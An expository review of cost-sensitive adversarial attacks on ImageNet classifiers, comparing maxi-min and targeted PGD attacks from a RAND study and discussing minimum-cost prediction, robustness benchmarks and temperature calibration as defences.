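Statisticians had studied this quantity long before anyone attacked a neural network with it. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe a game between a Decision Maker, who picks an action, and Nature, which picks the outcome. For any probability distribution P over outcomes they define

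H(P) = the lowest expected loss that any action achieves when the outcome follows P.

They call H the generalised entropy of P. H is the ordinary (Shannon) entropy when the action is to announce a probability for every outcome and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. When the action is to name a class and the loss comes from a cost matrix, H is the maxi-min objective, so the maxi-min attacker tries to maximise the model's entropy as defined by the cost matrix.

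The costs change which class distribution has the highest entropy. Shannon entropy over three classes is highest at an even split. Under the three-class matrix, an even split has an entropy of only 2, because the predictor can always output class 3 and incur a cost of 3 two times out of three. Moving some probability away from class 3 raises the expected cost of that answer and increases the entropy to 2.4.

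Nothing can raise it further, and the reason is short. The predictor's mix of 12%, 12% and 76% costs exactly 2.4 whatever the true class is, so it costs 2.4 under any probabilities at all. The cheapest single label can't cost more than an average over labels. Hence the lowest expected cost is never above 2.4. Grünwald and Dawid prove the general version, in which any equilibrium of the game pairs a distribution of maximum entropy with an action that minimises the worst-case expected loss. (They credit the result for Shannon entropy to Flemming Topsøe, who published it in 1979.)

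They also show that generalised entropy is always concave. It therefore has no local maxima on the simplex below the global maximum, and an attacker who could adjust the probabilities directly would always find that maximum. PGD adjusts pixels instead. Because the network maps pixels to probabilities, the entropy can have almost any shape as a function of the pixels, and the box may not contain an image that reaches the maximum.

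But the predictor can't choose a safe strategy from the worst-case distribution alone. Against (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) every label has an expected cost of 2.4, so every strategy is a best response, including "always 1", which costs 10 if the opponent switches to class 3. Only one mix limits the expected cost to 2.4 whatever the opponent does. Grünwald and Dawid make the same point with two outcomes and equal costs. The worst case there is a fair coin, against which every guess is equally good, but only random guessing with equal probabilities is safe against a biased coin. A defender who applies the minimum-cost rule at such a point finds the labels tied and has no reason from the rule to prefer the safe mix.

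The theory also covers cases where the predictor knows that the distribution lies in some restricted family. This limits Nature's choices and can reverse the advice. Suppose the predictor knows that class 3 makes up at most 10% of cases. Nature's best mix becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the value of the game drops from 2.4 to 1.45. The predictor should now choose labels 1 and 2 with equal probability and never output class 3, which it output 76% of the time without this limit.

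Statisticians have an older term for the opponent's equilibrium mix, the least favourable prior, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still uses. The paper also covers players who care about regret, which is the loss beyond that of the best decision in hindsight. When the cost matrix has zeros on its diagonal, regret equals loss, because the best label in hindsight always has zero loss.

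Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticise preparing for the worst case, and they warn that all minimax methods have problems. One of those problems appears here, because the safe mix incurs a cost of 2.4 even when the true class is always 1, while a predictor that had noticed this would incur no cost.

### Training against an opponent who picks the labels

A predictor who sees an image can do better than one who knows only the cost matrix. *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) extends the matrix game into a method for training classifiers that use their inputs. The method was designed to solve a computational problem and involves no attacker. Finding the classifier with the lowest actual cost on a set of training examples is generally intractable, so the usual methods replace the cost with a smoother function. Asif and colleagues instead keep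 the actual cost and treat the properties of the training data as uncertain.

*Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method in full. For each input, the predictor chooses probabilities for the labels it will output, and an opponent chooses probabilities for the true label. The opponent tries to maximise the cost but has to reproduce certain averages from the training data, such as how strongly each feature goes with each class. Without that constraint, the opponent would play (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on every input, and the predictor could only respond with the same mix of labels each time, whatever the input.

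The constraint enters through scores. The classifier learns a score f(B) for each class B, and every input then has a small matrix game of its own, in which f(B) is added to every entry of column B. The training loss for an example with true label y is

loss = (value of the game with the scores added) − f(y).

If all three scores are zero, only the cost matrix matters, and the loss is 2.4 whatever the label. If class 1 leads the other two by 2 points, the loss falls to about 1.85 for an example of class 1 and rises to about 3.85 for any other. These figures and the ones below come from solving the formula for the RAND study's three-class matrix. The loss reaches zero only when the score of the true class y leads each other class B by at least C(y, B), the cost of outputting y when the truth is B. Ruling out a class therefore takes a larger lead when missing it has a higher cost. An example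 of class 1 needs a lead of 1 over class 2 but 10 over class 3, while an example of class 3 needs a lead of only 3 over each of the others.

For a general cost matrix, each of these small games is a linear programme. Equal costs make the game much easier to solve. Fathony and colleagues prove that the opponent can then always do best by choosing a group of classes and spreading the probability evenly over it. A thousand classes have 2^1000 − 1 possible groups, but sorting the classes by score and adding them one at a time until the loss stops rising is enough to find the best one. *Adversarial Prediction Games for Multivariate Losses* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2015) extends the game to losses that depend on many predictions at once, as in ranking search results. The number of options there grows exponentially with the number of predictions, so the method adds options only as they are needed.

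Later work made the link to entropy explicit and added guarantees. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez, 2020) describes classifiers trained against the distribution of highest generalised entropy within an uncertainty set, a set of distributions compatible with the training data. If the real distribution lies in the set, the classifier's expected loss is at most that maximum entropy. In the same line of work, *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) treats the case of equal costs.

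Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, train deep networks this way, again without a cost matrix. They derive a formula for how the worst-case opponent responds to the classifier. In one setting, the opponent takes the square roots of the classifier's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so if the classifier gives two classes 80% and 20%, the opponent gives them 67% and 33%. The opponent always makes a confident prediction less confident, much as a maxi-min attacker would. The method was more accurate and better calibrated than earlier versions of the same loss, especially when some training labels were wrong, as one would expect from training against an opponent who picks labels.

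### Picking the labels and altering the inputs

The opponent in Asif and colleagues' game can change an input's true label, within what the training data allow, but not the input itself. The attacker in the RAND study instead alters the image, within the box, while its true label stays the same. Guarantees from the first kind of game therefore don't carry over to the second. For instance, Bondugula and colleagues assume that the classifier's inputs follow their true distribution, which altered images don't.

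García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, study the second kind of opponent, who can move an input up to a set distance but cannot change its label. They ask what is the lowest loss any classifier could achieve, including classifiers that no network could represent. The answer depends on which inputs of different classes the attacker can turn into the same altered input, and the matrix game applies again here.

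Suppose an image of class 1 and an image of class 3 are equally common, and the attacker can alter both into the same blurred picture. A classifier that sees the picture can't know which image it came from. Outputting class 1 costs 5 on average, class 2 costs 5.5 and class 3 costs 1.5, so no classifier can get below 1.5 on this pair. At that one picture the attacker has in effect gained the power to pick the true class. The lowest expected loss, Grünwald and Dawid's entropy, accordingly appears inside García Trillos and García Trillos's main theorem. (They work out the details for standard training losses and not for a cost matrix, but the theorem covers any loss that is convex in the classifier's output probabilities, and the average cost is.)

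Where no such overlaps exist, the bound is zero, and some classifier could in principle resist every attack. This is very likely true of ImageNet. The RAND study's attacks change each pixel by at most 16 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so two photographs can become the same picture only if none of their pixels differ by more than 32 levels. Photographs of different things are almost never that close. The cost an attacker inflicts there reflects the network's weaknesses, and the value of the matrix game is not a lower bound on it.

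### Benchmarks for the ImageNet costs

The matrix game provides a scale for judging the measured costs. The figures below are calculated from the published matrix, not measured. The matrix sets costs of 1 within the insensitive group, 2 within the sensitive group, 5 for a false alarm and 200 for a miss.

All 900 insensitive classes have the same costs, and so do all 100 sensitive ones, so the opponent loses nothing by treating the classes within each group alike. Let s be the total probability of the sensitive classes. The expected costs are

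- for outputting an insensitive class: (899/900) × (1 − s) + 200s
- for outputting a sensitive class: 5(1 − s) + 2 × (99/100) × s

The expected costs of predicting a random sensitive class and a random insensitive class are equal when s, the total probability of the sensitive classes, is about 0.0198. This is therefore the maxi-min point, and the expected cost there is about 4.94. The predictor's matching strategy is to output a random sensitive class 98.5% of the time and a random insensitive class otherwise.

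An attacker can get close to this maximum without spreading the probability over a thousand classes. Suppose the network is correctly certain that an image belongs to some insensitive class. Moving 2.4% of the probability to a single sensitive class raises the lowest expected cost from 0 to 4.88. The correct class still has more than 97%, so a maximum-probability defender makes no error, but a minimum-cost defender is on the verge of switching to the sensitive label, which would cost 5.

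With a sensitive image, by contrast, if the network is certain of the right class, the attacker has to move nearly all the probability to insensitive classes to maximise the maxi-min objective. If it all goes to one such class, a maximum-probability defender makes the error that costs 200 once half the probability has moved, while a minimum-cost defender doesn't make it until about 97.6% has moved. The objective stops rising at that same point, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing the image further. From the matrix alone, we would therefore expect the attack to do much more damage to maximum-probability defenders.

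What the defender actually pays also depends on how common each class is. ImageNet's validation set has equally many images of every class, so 10% of them are sensitive. That gives these averages:

| what happens | average cost per image |
|---|---|
| **the defender always outputs one sensitive class** | 4.70 |
| **every attack with a random target succeeds** | 19.3 |
| **the defender always outputs one insensitive class** | 20.9 |
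| **every attack causes the costliest error** | 24.5 |

The first figure, 4.70, is 0.9 × 5 for the insensitive images plus 0.099 × 2 for the images of the other 99 sensitive classes. It holds whatever the attacker does to the images, because this defender never looks at them. It is lower than 4.94 because the attacker can't change the share of sensitive images, which is 10%, well above the 2% an opponent would choose. A defender whose cost under attack is more than 4.70 would do better to ignore the images.

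The last figure is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200, and no attack can exceed it. Attacks with random targets would reach most of that figure if they always succeeded, because about nine in ten wrong labels for a sensitive image are insensitive. Choosing the target by its cost would then add only about a quarter to the damage.

A maxi-min attack that fully succeeded would move every image to the same point in the simplex, so a defender with a fixed tie-breaking rule would give every image the same label. The defender's average cost would be 4.70 if that label is sensitive and 20.9 if it is insensitive. The model's own expected cost is 4.94 in both cases.

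## How did cost-raising attacks compare with targeted attacks in experiments?

Judging from the cost matrix alone, a maxi-min attack seemed likely to do much more damage to maximum-probability defenders than to minimum-cost ones, and it did so in the RAND study's 2019 experiment. To the researchers' surprise, aiming for the costliest label did hardly any more harm than aiming for a random one.

### The experiment

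Hartnett and colleagues attacked each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with all three objectives. They used one network, ResNeXt-101, to make the altered images, then tested them on that network (white-box) and on two others, ResNet-152 Denoise and ResNet-152 Baseline (black-box). Another research group had trained all three networks on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Hartnett and colleagues chose such networks because they expected many organisations to know about the threat and take precautions.

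The attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Each attack started at a random point in that box and took 10 PGD steps of 1.6 levels. The white-box results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals for the costs:

| attack | accuracy, maximum-probability | average cost, maximum-probability | accuracy, minimum-cost | average cost, minimum-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
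| **random target** | 57.0% | 8.44 ± 0.34 | 41.4% | 2.94 ± 0.08 |
| **cost-targeted** | 56.9% | 8.45 ± 0.34 | 41.0% | 2.98 ± 0.08 |
| **maxi-min** | 60.1% | 13.94 ± 0.44 | 49.2% | 3.50 ± 0.16 |

The maxi-min attack more than doubled the average cost of maximum-probability prediction, from 6.47 on unaltered images, while the targeted attacks added only about 2. But the maxi-min attack caused the fewest errors of the three, so it would seem the weakest if judged only by accuracy.

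The cost-raising attack's lead was smaller against minimum-cost prediction, but still larger than the confidence intervals. The two targeted attacks differed by an amount well within the intervals under both prediction rules.

No attack produced a cost close to 24.5, the maximum possible under the matrix. Still, under every attack, the maximum-probability defender incurred a higher cost than the 4.70 it would have incurred by ignoring the images and always giving the same sensitive label.

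### Which errors the attacks caused

Under the RAND matrix, a wrong label drawn at random costs 19.3 on average. The two targeted attacks made the defender get 43% of images wrong, which would cost about 8.3 per image if the errors were random. The actual costs were 8.44 and 8.45, so these errors were about as harmful as random ones. The maxi-min attack made the defender get 39.9% of images wrong, but it cost 13.94 per image, compared with 7.7 for random errors at the same rate.

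The published figures can also be used to estimate how many sensitive images the defender missed by labelling them insensitive. A miss costs 200 and every other error costs 5 or less, so misses account for most of the variation in cost between images. The width of a confidence interval therefore indicates how common misses were.

Take the random-target attack on the minimum-cost defender. An interval of ±0.08 over 50,000 images implies a standard deviation of about 9, and so a mean squared cost of about 92. Each miss contributes 200², or 40,000, to the sum of squares, while a false alarm contributes 25. Even if half of all images were false alarms, they would explain only 12 or so of the 92. The rest implies that misses were about 0.2% of all images, or 2% of the sensitive ones. Repeating the calculation gives these estimates:

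| attack | sensitive images missed, maximum-probability | sensitive images missed, minimum-cost |
|---|---|---|
| **none** | 30% | 5% |
| **random target** | 39% | 2% |
| **cost-targeted** | 39% | 2% |
| **maxi-min** | 67% | 8% |

(The average costs and accuracies give a separate range for each figure in the first column, and all four estimates fall inside.)

The maxi-min attack thus made the maximum-probability defender miss two thirds of the sensitive images. As the cost matrix suggested, the attack moves nearly all of a sensitive image's probability to insensitive classes, but only a couple of per cent of an insensitive image's probability to sensitive classes, which rarely changes the most probable class. The attack therefore causes fewer errors but a much higher cost.

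Against the minimum-cost defender, the targeted attacks seem to have reduced misses from about 5% of sensitive images to 2%. A likely explanation is that ten steps were enough to take probability away from the true class but too few to concentrate it on the target, so it spread over many classes, some of them sensitive. A minimum-cost defender needs only a little probability on the sensitive classes to choose one of them. The cost still rose because the defender now gave sensitive labels to many insensitive images. By the same arithmetic, nearly half of all images became false alarms, each costing 5.

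Hartnett and colleagues point out that a random target is often one of the costliest anyway, which would explain why the choice of target mattered so little. But it can't explain why both targeted attacks did so badly. The networks' training is important here, because their makers had trained them on targeted adversarial examples. The experiment therefore compared two attacks of a kind the networks had been trained to resist with one that had a different objective. Hartnett and colleagues accordingly conclude only that targeted attacks are a poor way to raise the cost on resistant networks like these. They did not test an ordinary untargeted attack, which would have shown whether the maxi-min attack did better because it used the cost matrix or merely because it had no target.

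### Attacks on networks the attacker cannot see

The images made on ResNeXt-101 also raised costs on the other two networks:

| defending network | attack | average cost, maximum-probability | average cost, minimum-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-152 Denoise** | random target | 8.80 ± 0.35 | 2.98 ± 0.11 |
| | cost-targeted | 8.87 ± 0.35 | 3.07 ± 0.12 |
| | maxi-min | 11.68 ± 0.40 | 3.66 ± 0.17 |
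| **ResNet-152 Baseline** | random target | 9.47 ± 0.36 | 3.24 ± 0.13 |
| | cost-targeted | 9.48 ± 0.36 | 3.29 ± 0.13 |
| | maxi-min | 12.03 ± 0.41 | 3.99 ± 0.18 |

The attacks rank in the same order as before, and the maxi-min attack again left the maximum-probability defender with the highest accuracy, by about three points. Some of these costs are higher than the white-box ones only because both networks were less accurate to begin with, so the increase over unaltered images is a fairer measure. Against maximum-probability prediction, the maxi-min attack added 7.5 to the cost in the white-box test and about 4.4 in the black-box tests, losing roughly two fifths of its effect. Against minimum-cost prediction, it lost hardly any of its effect, adding 1.1 in the white-box test and 1.0 to 1.1 in the black-box tests.

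The attacker in these tests worked on a network with the same kind of protection as its targets. That probably helped, since *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) found that attacks made on defended networks transfer better to other defended networks.

### Ten steps or a thousand

Ten steps of 1.6 levels can move a pixel at most 16 levels, but the box is 32 levels wide, so a pixel that starts at the wrong end can get only as far as the middle. Even if the gradient at every pixel kept the same sign throughout, the average pixel would end up 12 levels from its original value in the useful direction, out of a possible 16.

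Hartnett and colleagues also ran longer white-box attacks, with up to 1,000 steps, on 10,000 of the images. Many of the attacks became significantly more effective up to about 100 or 200 steps. With more steps, the cost-targeted attack did more damage than the random-target attack under both prediction rules, as expected when an attack has time to reach its target. The maxi-min attack remained by far the most effective against maximum-probability prediction, but against minimum-cost prediction its results worsened relative to those of the targeted attacks.

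This fits the different aims of the two attacks. A targeted attack keeps gaining as the predicted probabilities approach the target class's corner of the simplex, whereas the maxi-min attack has little left to gain once a minimum-cost defender's options have nearly the same expected cost.

The longer runs are less precise than the main experiment because they used a fifth of the images. Their intervals are a little over twice as wide, so ±0.16 becomes about ±0.36, while the maxi-min attack's lead against minimum-cost prediction at ten steps was only 0.52. Hartnett and colleagues say they wanted a larger sample but lacked the computing power.

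The ten-step figures give a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. They also rank the three objectives for an attacker who stops early, but a white-box attacker has little reason to stop early. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) quotes an influential earlier paper by Athalye and others, which held that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations is not meaningful. Eykholt and colleagues, however, think that researchers assume attackers are too capable, because real attackers rarely have a copy of the model and those who probe a live system with many queries are easy to notice. That is a good objection to the white-box assumption, but it doesn't justify the ten-step limit, since an attacker who does have a copy can run a thousand steps on it as discreetly as ten.

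Ten steps can be enough in a smaller box. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* attacked a network that labels species and measured accuracies of 13.85%, 11.44%, 11.07% and 11.06% after 5, 10, 50 and 100 steps. Each step was one level, and the network had been trained on alterations of up to 4 levels. If the test used the same limit, ten steps were enough to cross the whole box.

### How researchers test robustness now

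Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. With a fixed step size, PGD's objective tends to level off after a few steps, often well below what a better search would find. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size equal to the width of the box. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

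The other weakness Croce and Hein found is in the usual objective, the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of this loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. On one published defence, this happened for nearly every pixel. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, restored the gradient and showed how weak the defence was. Croce and Hein therefore proposed an objective that such rescaling doesn't affect. It is the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall.

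The maxi-min objective has the same weakness. Its gradient with respect to each score shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain of one class, whereas a targeted attack's gradient with respect to the target's score is then largest. This probably mattered little in the RAND study, since adversarially trained networks are rarely that certain, but it could make an overconfident network look safe from maxi-min attacks.

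Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two of them use Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other aimed at nine target classes in turn with a version of the new objective. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the network's outputs. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than ten percentage points lower.

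AutoAttack became the standard test on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that also invites attacks tailored to particular defences. It was still the standard in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The usual ImageNet test allows changes of 4 levels per pixel, a quarter of the RAND limit, and counts any wrong label as a success. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes this as harder to defend against than the targeted attacks in some earlier ImageNet work. The RAND networks' 57% accuracy at 16 levels therefore does not show that they were especially robust by today's standards.

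Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give results for four strong ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images, with changes of up to 4 levels:

| network | unaltered images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-101** | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| **ViT-B/16** | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| **ConvNeXt-L** | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
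| **Swin-L** | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even 100 steps of PGD thus overstated the accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points, and by most for the weakest network.

Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 robust ImageNet models on it, none newer than 2024. Their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 46.69%. The best model reached 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary classifier in the comparison reached 91%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model outside that list, 11.4 points above the previous record. That model has a billion parameters and was trained on about a billion images. The best published classifiers still fail on about three images in ten when an attacker may change each pixel by 4 levels.

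All these figures are error rates that don't weight errors by cost. Under AutoAttack, confusing two breeds of dog counts the same as missing a tumour. A robust accuracy of 71% limits costly errors to the remaining 29% of inputs, but it doesn't show how many of those errors an attacker could make costly.

### Attacks that aim for distant categories

Other researchers have studied harmful errors by grouping classes into a hierarchy and counting an error as worse the further the predicted class is from the true one. Their experiments test the same idea, that an attacker can accept fewer errors in exchange for more severe ones, but without a 200-to-1 cost ratio.

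*A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* uses photographs of 1,010 species arranged in an evolutionary tree. The severity of an error is the number of levels from the true and predicted species up to their closest common ancestor. The paper compares ordinary untargeted PGD with three variants, all run for 50 steps. One variant considers only wrong species close to the true one, and another considers only distant species. The third, the node-based attack, treats each branch at a chosen height as a single class, scored by its highest-scoring species, and is designed to move the image out of its true branch.

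The node-based attack caused the most severe errors but succeeded less often. When it succeeded, the wrong species was on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels further away than under ordinary PGD, depending on the chosen height. The attack on nearby species succeeded more often but caused less severe errors, and at two settings it lowered accuracy slightly more than ordinary PGD did. The maxi-min attack showed the same pattern against maximum-probability prediction, although the species experiments used a different dataset, a different measure of harm and no cost matrix.

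Results for a version of AutoAttack that includes the node-based attack suggest that fewer but worse errors can do more harm in total. This attack left one network with 16.65% accuracy and an average severity of 4.32 levels per error, or 3.6 levels per image. Ordinary PGD left a network of the same type with 12.33% accuracy and 3.20 levels per error, or 2.8 per image. The combined attack therefore did nearly 30% more harm in total. Part of the increase may come from AutoAttack's better search, though, and the combined attack also targeted images that the network already labelled with the wrong species in the right branch.

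Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, worked with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes and 20 broader categories. They first checked where the errors from ordinary untargeted attacks fall. On an adversarially trained network, 39% of the wrong labels were still in the right category, against 5% for a category picked at random. The figure for errors on unaltered images was 36%, so the attack caused many more errors without making the typical error any worse. (The RAND study could not show this effect, because it assigned classes to the sensitive group at random. Where the costly boundary runs between natural categories, an attacker who ignores costs will cross it less often, and one who aims across it has more to gain.)

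Ma and colleagues then tried to push each image out of its true category by running a targeted attack on every class outside that category, one after another, until one succeeded. With 200 steps and changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, the adversarially trained network still chose the right category for 37.02% of images under the untargeted attack, while the exhaustive search failed on 24.00%. The search was slow, so they ran it on only 1,000 images. Going from 20 steps to 200 changed either figure by less than a percentage point, so the choice of objective mattered far more than the number of steps.

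Targeted attacks are therefore not inherently bad at causing harmful errors. The RAND study gave each image a single target and ten steps, on networks whose training had prepared them for that kind of attack. Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of such training, using one network trained on attacks with a random target outside the true category and another trained on untargeted attacks. The first network put more images in the right category under the untargeted test (40.84% against 37.02%) but fewer under the exhaustive search (21.00% against 24.00%). The RAND networks may have a similar weakness. If so, an attacker who tried several costly labels per image could do considerably more damage than the 8.45 measured with one.

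## How much does the defender gain from minimum-cost predictions and calibrated probabilities?

Of the many changes a defender can make without retraining the network, the easiest is to the prediction rule. In the RAND study, this change reduced the defender's costs far more than anything else it tried.

### Changing the rule

On unaltered images, maximum-probability prediction with ResNeXt-101 was right 68.3% of the time, with an average cost of 6.47 per image. Minimum-cost prediction from the same probabilities was right 61.2% of the time, with an average cost of 2.38. The defender therefore made about 3,550 more errors over the 50,000 images but reduced the total cost by 63%. Hartnett and colleagues report nearly the same proportional reduction for the other two networks, from 7.22 to 2.68 and from 7.73 to 2.91.

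The maximum-probability defender's cost of 6.47 is above the 4.70 benchmark for ignoring the images. Even without an attacker, then, a network that labels two thirds of its images correctly is worse than no network unless the defender takes the costs into account when choosing the label. The benefit of doing so persists under attack. None of the study's ten-step attacks raised a minimum-cost defender's cost above 4.16, which is lower than a maximum-probability defender's cost on unaltered images.

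The saving won't be this large everywhere. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on detecting credit card fraud, shows a smaller gain. The operator earns 2% on each honest payment, loses €10 by refusing one, and loses the full amount plus €20 by accepting a fraudulent one. The best threshold for refusing a payment therefore falls from a 33% probability of fraud for tiny amounts to about 2% for large ones. Accepting every payment in the test data earned €216,525, and a perfect classifier would have earned €251,032. A simple classifier earned €235,235 with the usual threshold of 50% and €238,123 with a threshold of 3%, a gain of about 1%. The gain was probably small because few payments had a fraud probability between 3% and 50%, so few decisions changed. In the RAND study, the network's predictions were uncertain for many images, and the decisions that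 changed were worth up to 200 each.

*TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make quick decisions, reports the difference in cost between the two rules as a standard measure and calls it the value of calibration. The name is a little misleading, because the difference was already 4.09 per image for the RAND defender before any calibration.

### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

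A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and popularised both the usual way to measure miscalibration and the usual fix.

The measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the most likely class, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

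ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose 60% of images fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 40% in a bin with 60% confidence and 58% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038.

The fix is temperature scaling. It divides every raw score z by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax step:

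p_T(A | x) = exp(z_A / T) / sum over B of exp(z_B / T)

Temperature scaling flattens the probabilities when the temperature T is above 1 and sharpens them when T is below 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result, so a defender who sees only the probabilities can do it too.

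Hartnett and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.055 for ResNeXt-101 on 5,000 images. A temperature of 1.124 gave the lowest ECE, 0.016. They seem to have fitted the temperature on the same images, which would make the second figure too low, but the effect should be small because they fitted only one number. Guo and colleagues had similar results for two ordinary ImageNet networks, where ECE fell from about 6% to about 2%.

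Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number. This doesn't change their order, so it has no effect on maximum-probability predictions. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the scores with this property, and recommend it for very accurate classifiers for that reason. But temperature scaling can change minimum-cost predictions, because they depend on the size of the probabilities as well as their order.

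With two classes and T = 1.124, an original probability of malignancy of 1.6% becomes 2.5%, which crosses the 2.4% threshold of the screening example and changes the label. Calibrating in this way gives the same labels as keeping the original probabilities and lowering the threshold to 1.56%, which is equivalent to raising the ratio of the two costs from 40 to about 63. More generally, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for two classes, moving the threshold does as well as recalibrating as long as the true rate never falls when the model's probability rises.

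With a thousand classes, even a mild temperature can move a lot of probability away from the most likely class, because so many small probabilities grow at once. Suppose the network gives the correct, insensitive class 88% and spreads the other 12% evenly over the remaining 999 classes. The 100 sensitive classes then total 1.2%, and the minimum-cost prediction is the correct class. After temperature scaling at 1.124, the correct class has 73% and the sensitive classes total 2.7%. The correct class is still by far the most likely, but its expected cost is now 5.6, against 4.9 for a sensitive label, so the defender switches to a sensitive label and raises a false alarm.

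### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The results for the RAND defender follow this pattern. In the lower four rows, the attacker has also calibrated, meaning that it runs PGD on the flattened probabilities. The last two columns are estimates based on the published costs, accuracies and confidence intervals, using the same method as the earlier estimates for missed images.

| images | defender | accuracy | average cost | sensitive images missed | false alarms, share of all images |
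|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **unaltered** | uncalibrated | 61.2% | 2.38 ± 0.13 | 5% | 22% |
| | calibrated | 57.5% | 2.35 ± 0.11 | 3–4% | 31% |
| **cost-targeted attack** | uncalibrated | 40.9% | 3.00 ± 0.09 | 2% | 49% |
| | calibrated | 33.7% | 3.25 ± 0.06 | 1% | 60% |
| **maxi-min attack** | uncalibrated | 55.0% | 4.16 ± 0.21 | 13% | 27% |
| | calibrated | 46.2% | 3.39 ± 0.14 | 6% | 43% |

In all three cases, calibration cut misses by about half and raised the false-alarm rate by around ten percentage points or more. Whether this lowers the cost depends on how many misses there were to begin with. On unaltered images the two effects cancelled out, and the cost difference of 0.03 is far too small to be meaningful. Under the cost-targeted attack, the defender was already missing very few sensitive images, so calibration mostly added false alarms and the cost rose by 0.25. The random-target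 attack gave almost the same result, with the cost rising from 2.95 to 3.22. Under the maxi-min attack there were many misses to prevent, and the cost fell by 0.77.

The attacker's calibration matters only for the maxi-min attack. Against an uncalibrated minimum-cost defender, it raised the damage from 3.50 to 4.16, while the targeted attacks gained at most 0.02. The two-class threshold suggests an explanation. The maxi-min attack aims for the point where the expected costs of the two labels are equal. Calibration flattens the attacker's probabilities, which puts this point where the uncalibrated probability of malignancy is 1.56%. That is below the uncalibrated defender's threshold of 2.4%, so the defender labels every image there "benign", which is correct for the benign images but misses the malignant ones at a cost of 200 each. Consistent with this, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 55.0% along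 with the cost when the attacker calibrated. If the defender also calibrates, the decision boundary moves to where the attacker has put the images, and the defender catches many of the malignant ones.

The defender gains little from calibrating its probabilities when the attacker hasn't calibrated. The maxi-min cost falls from 3.50 to 3.38, and the confidence intervals overlap.

At least part of this effect came from the temperature making the defender more cautious, rather than from more accurate probabilities. A defender could also become more cautious in other ways, such as by entering a higher cost for misses. Hartnett and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.124 because it gave the lowest ECE on clean images, but there is no reason it should also give the lowest cost under attack. They didn't test other temperatures in the attacks. Probabl's tutorial takes the more direct approach of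 choosing the threshold that earns the most money on held-out data. A defender who expects attacks could do the same with attacked images, but the result would depend on guessing the right attack.

### Calibrated where it matters?

The ECE measures calibration only for the most likely class, but a class with a probability of 2% often determines the minimum-cost prediction. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. Two models assign the same probability to an image showing no creature, but divide the rest differently between a person and an animal. Both outputs count the same towards the ECE, though the car may need to act differently. In the RAND setting, two models could both give an insensitive class 95%, with one giving the remaining 5% to sensitive classes and the other giving it to insensitive ones. Their minimum-cost predictions would differ,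 and the ECE would not show which model was closer to the truth.

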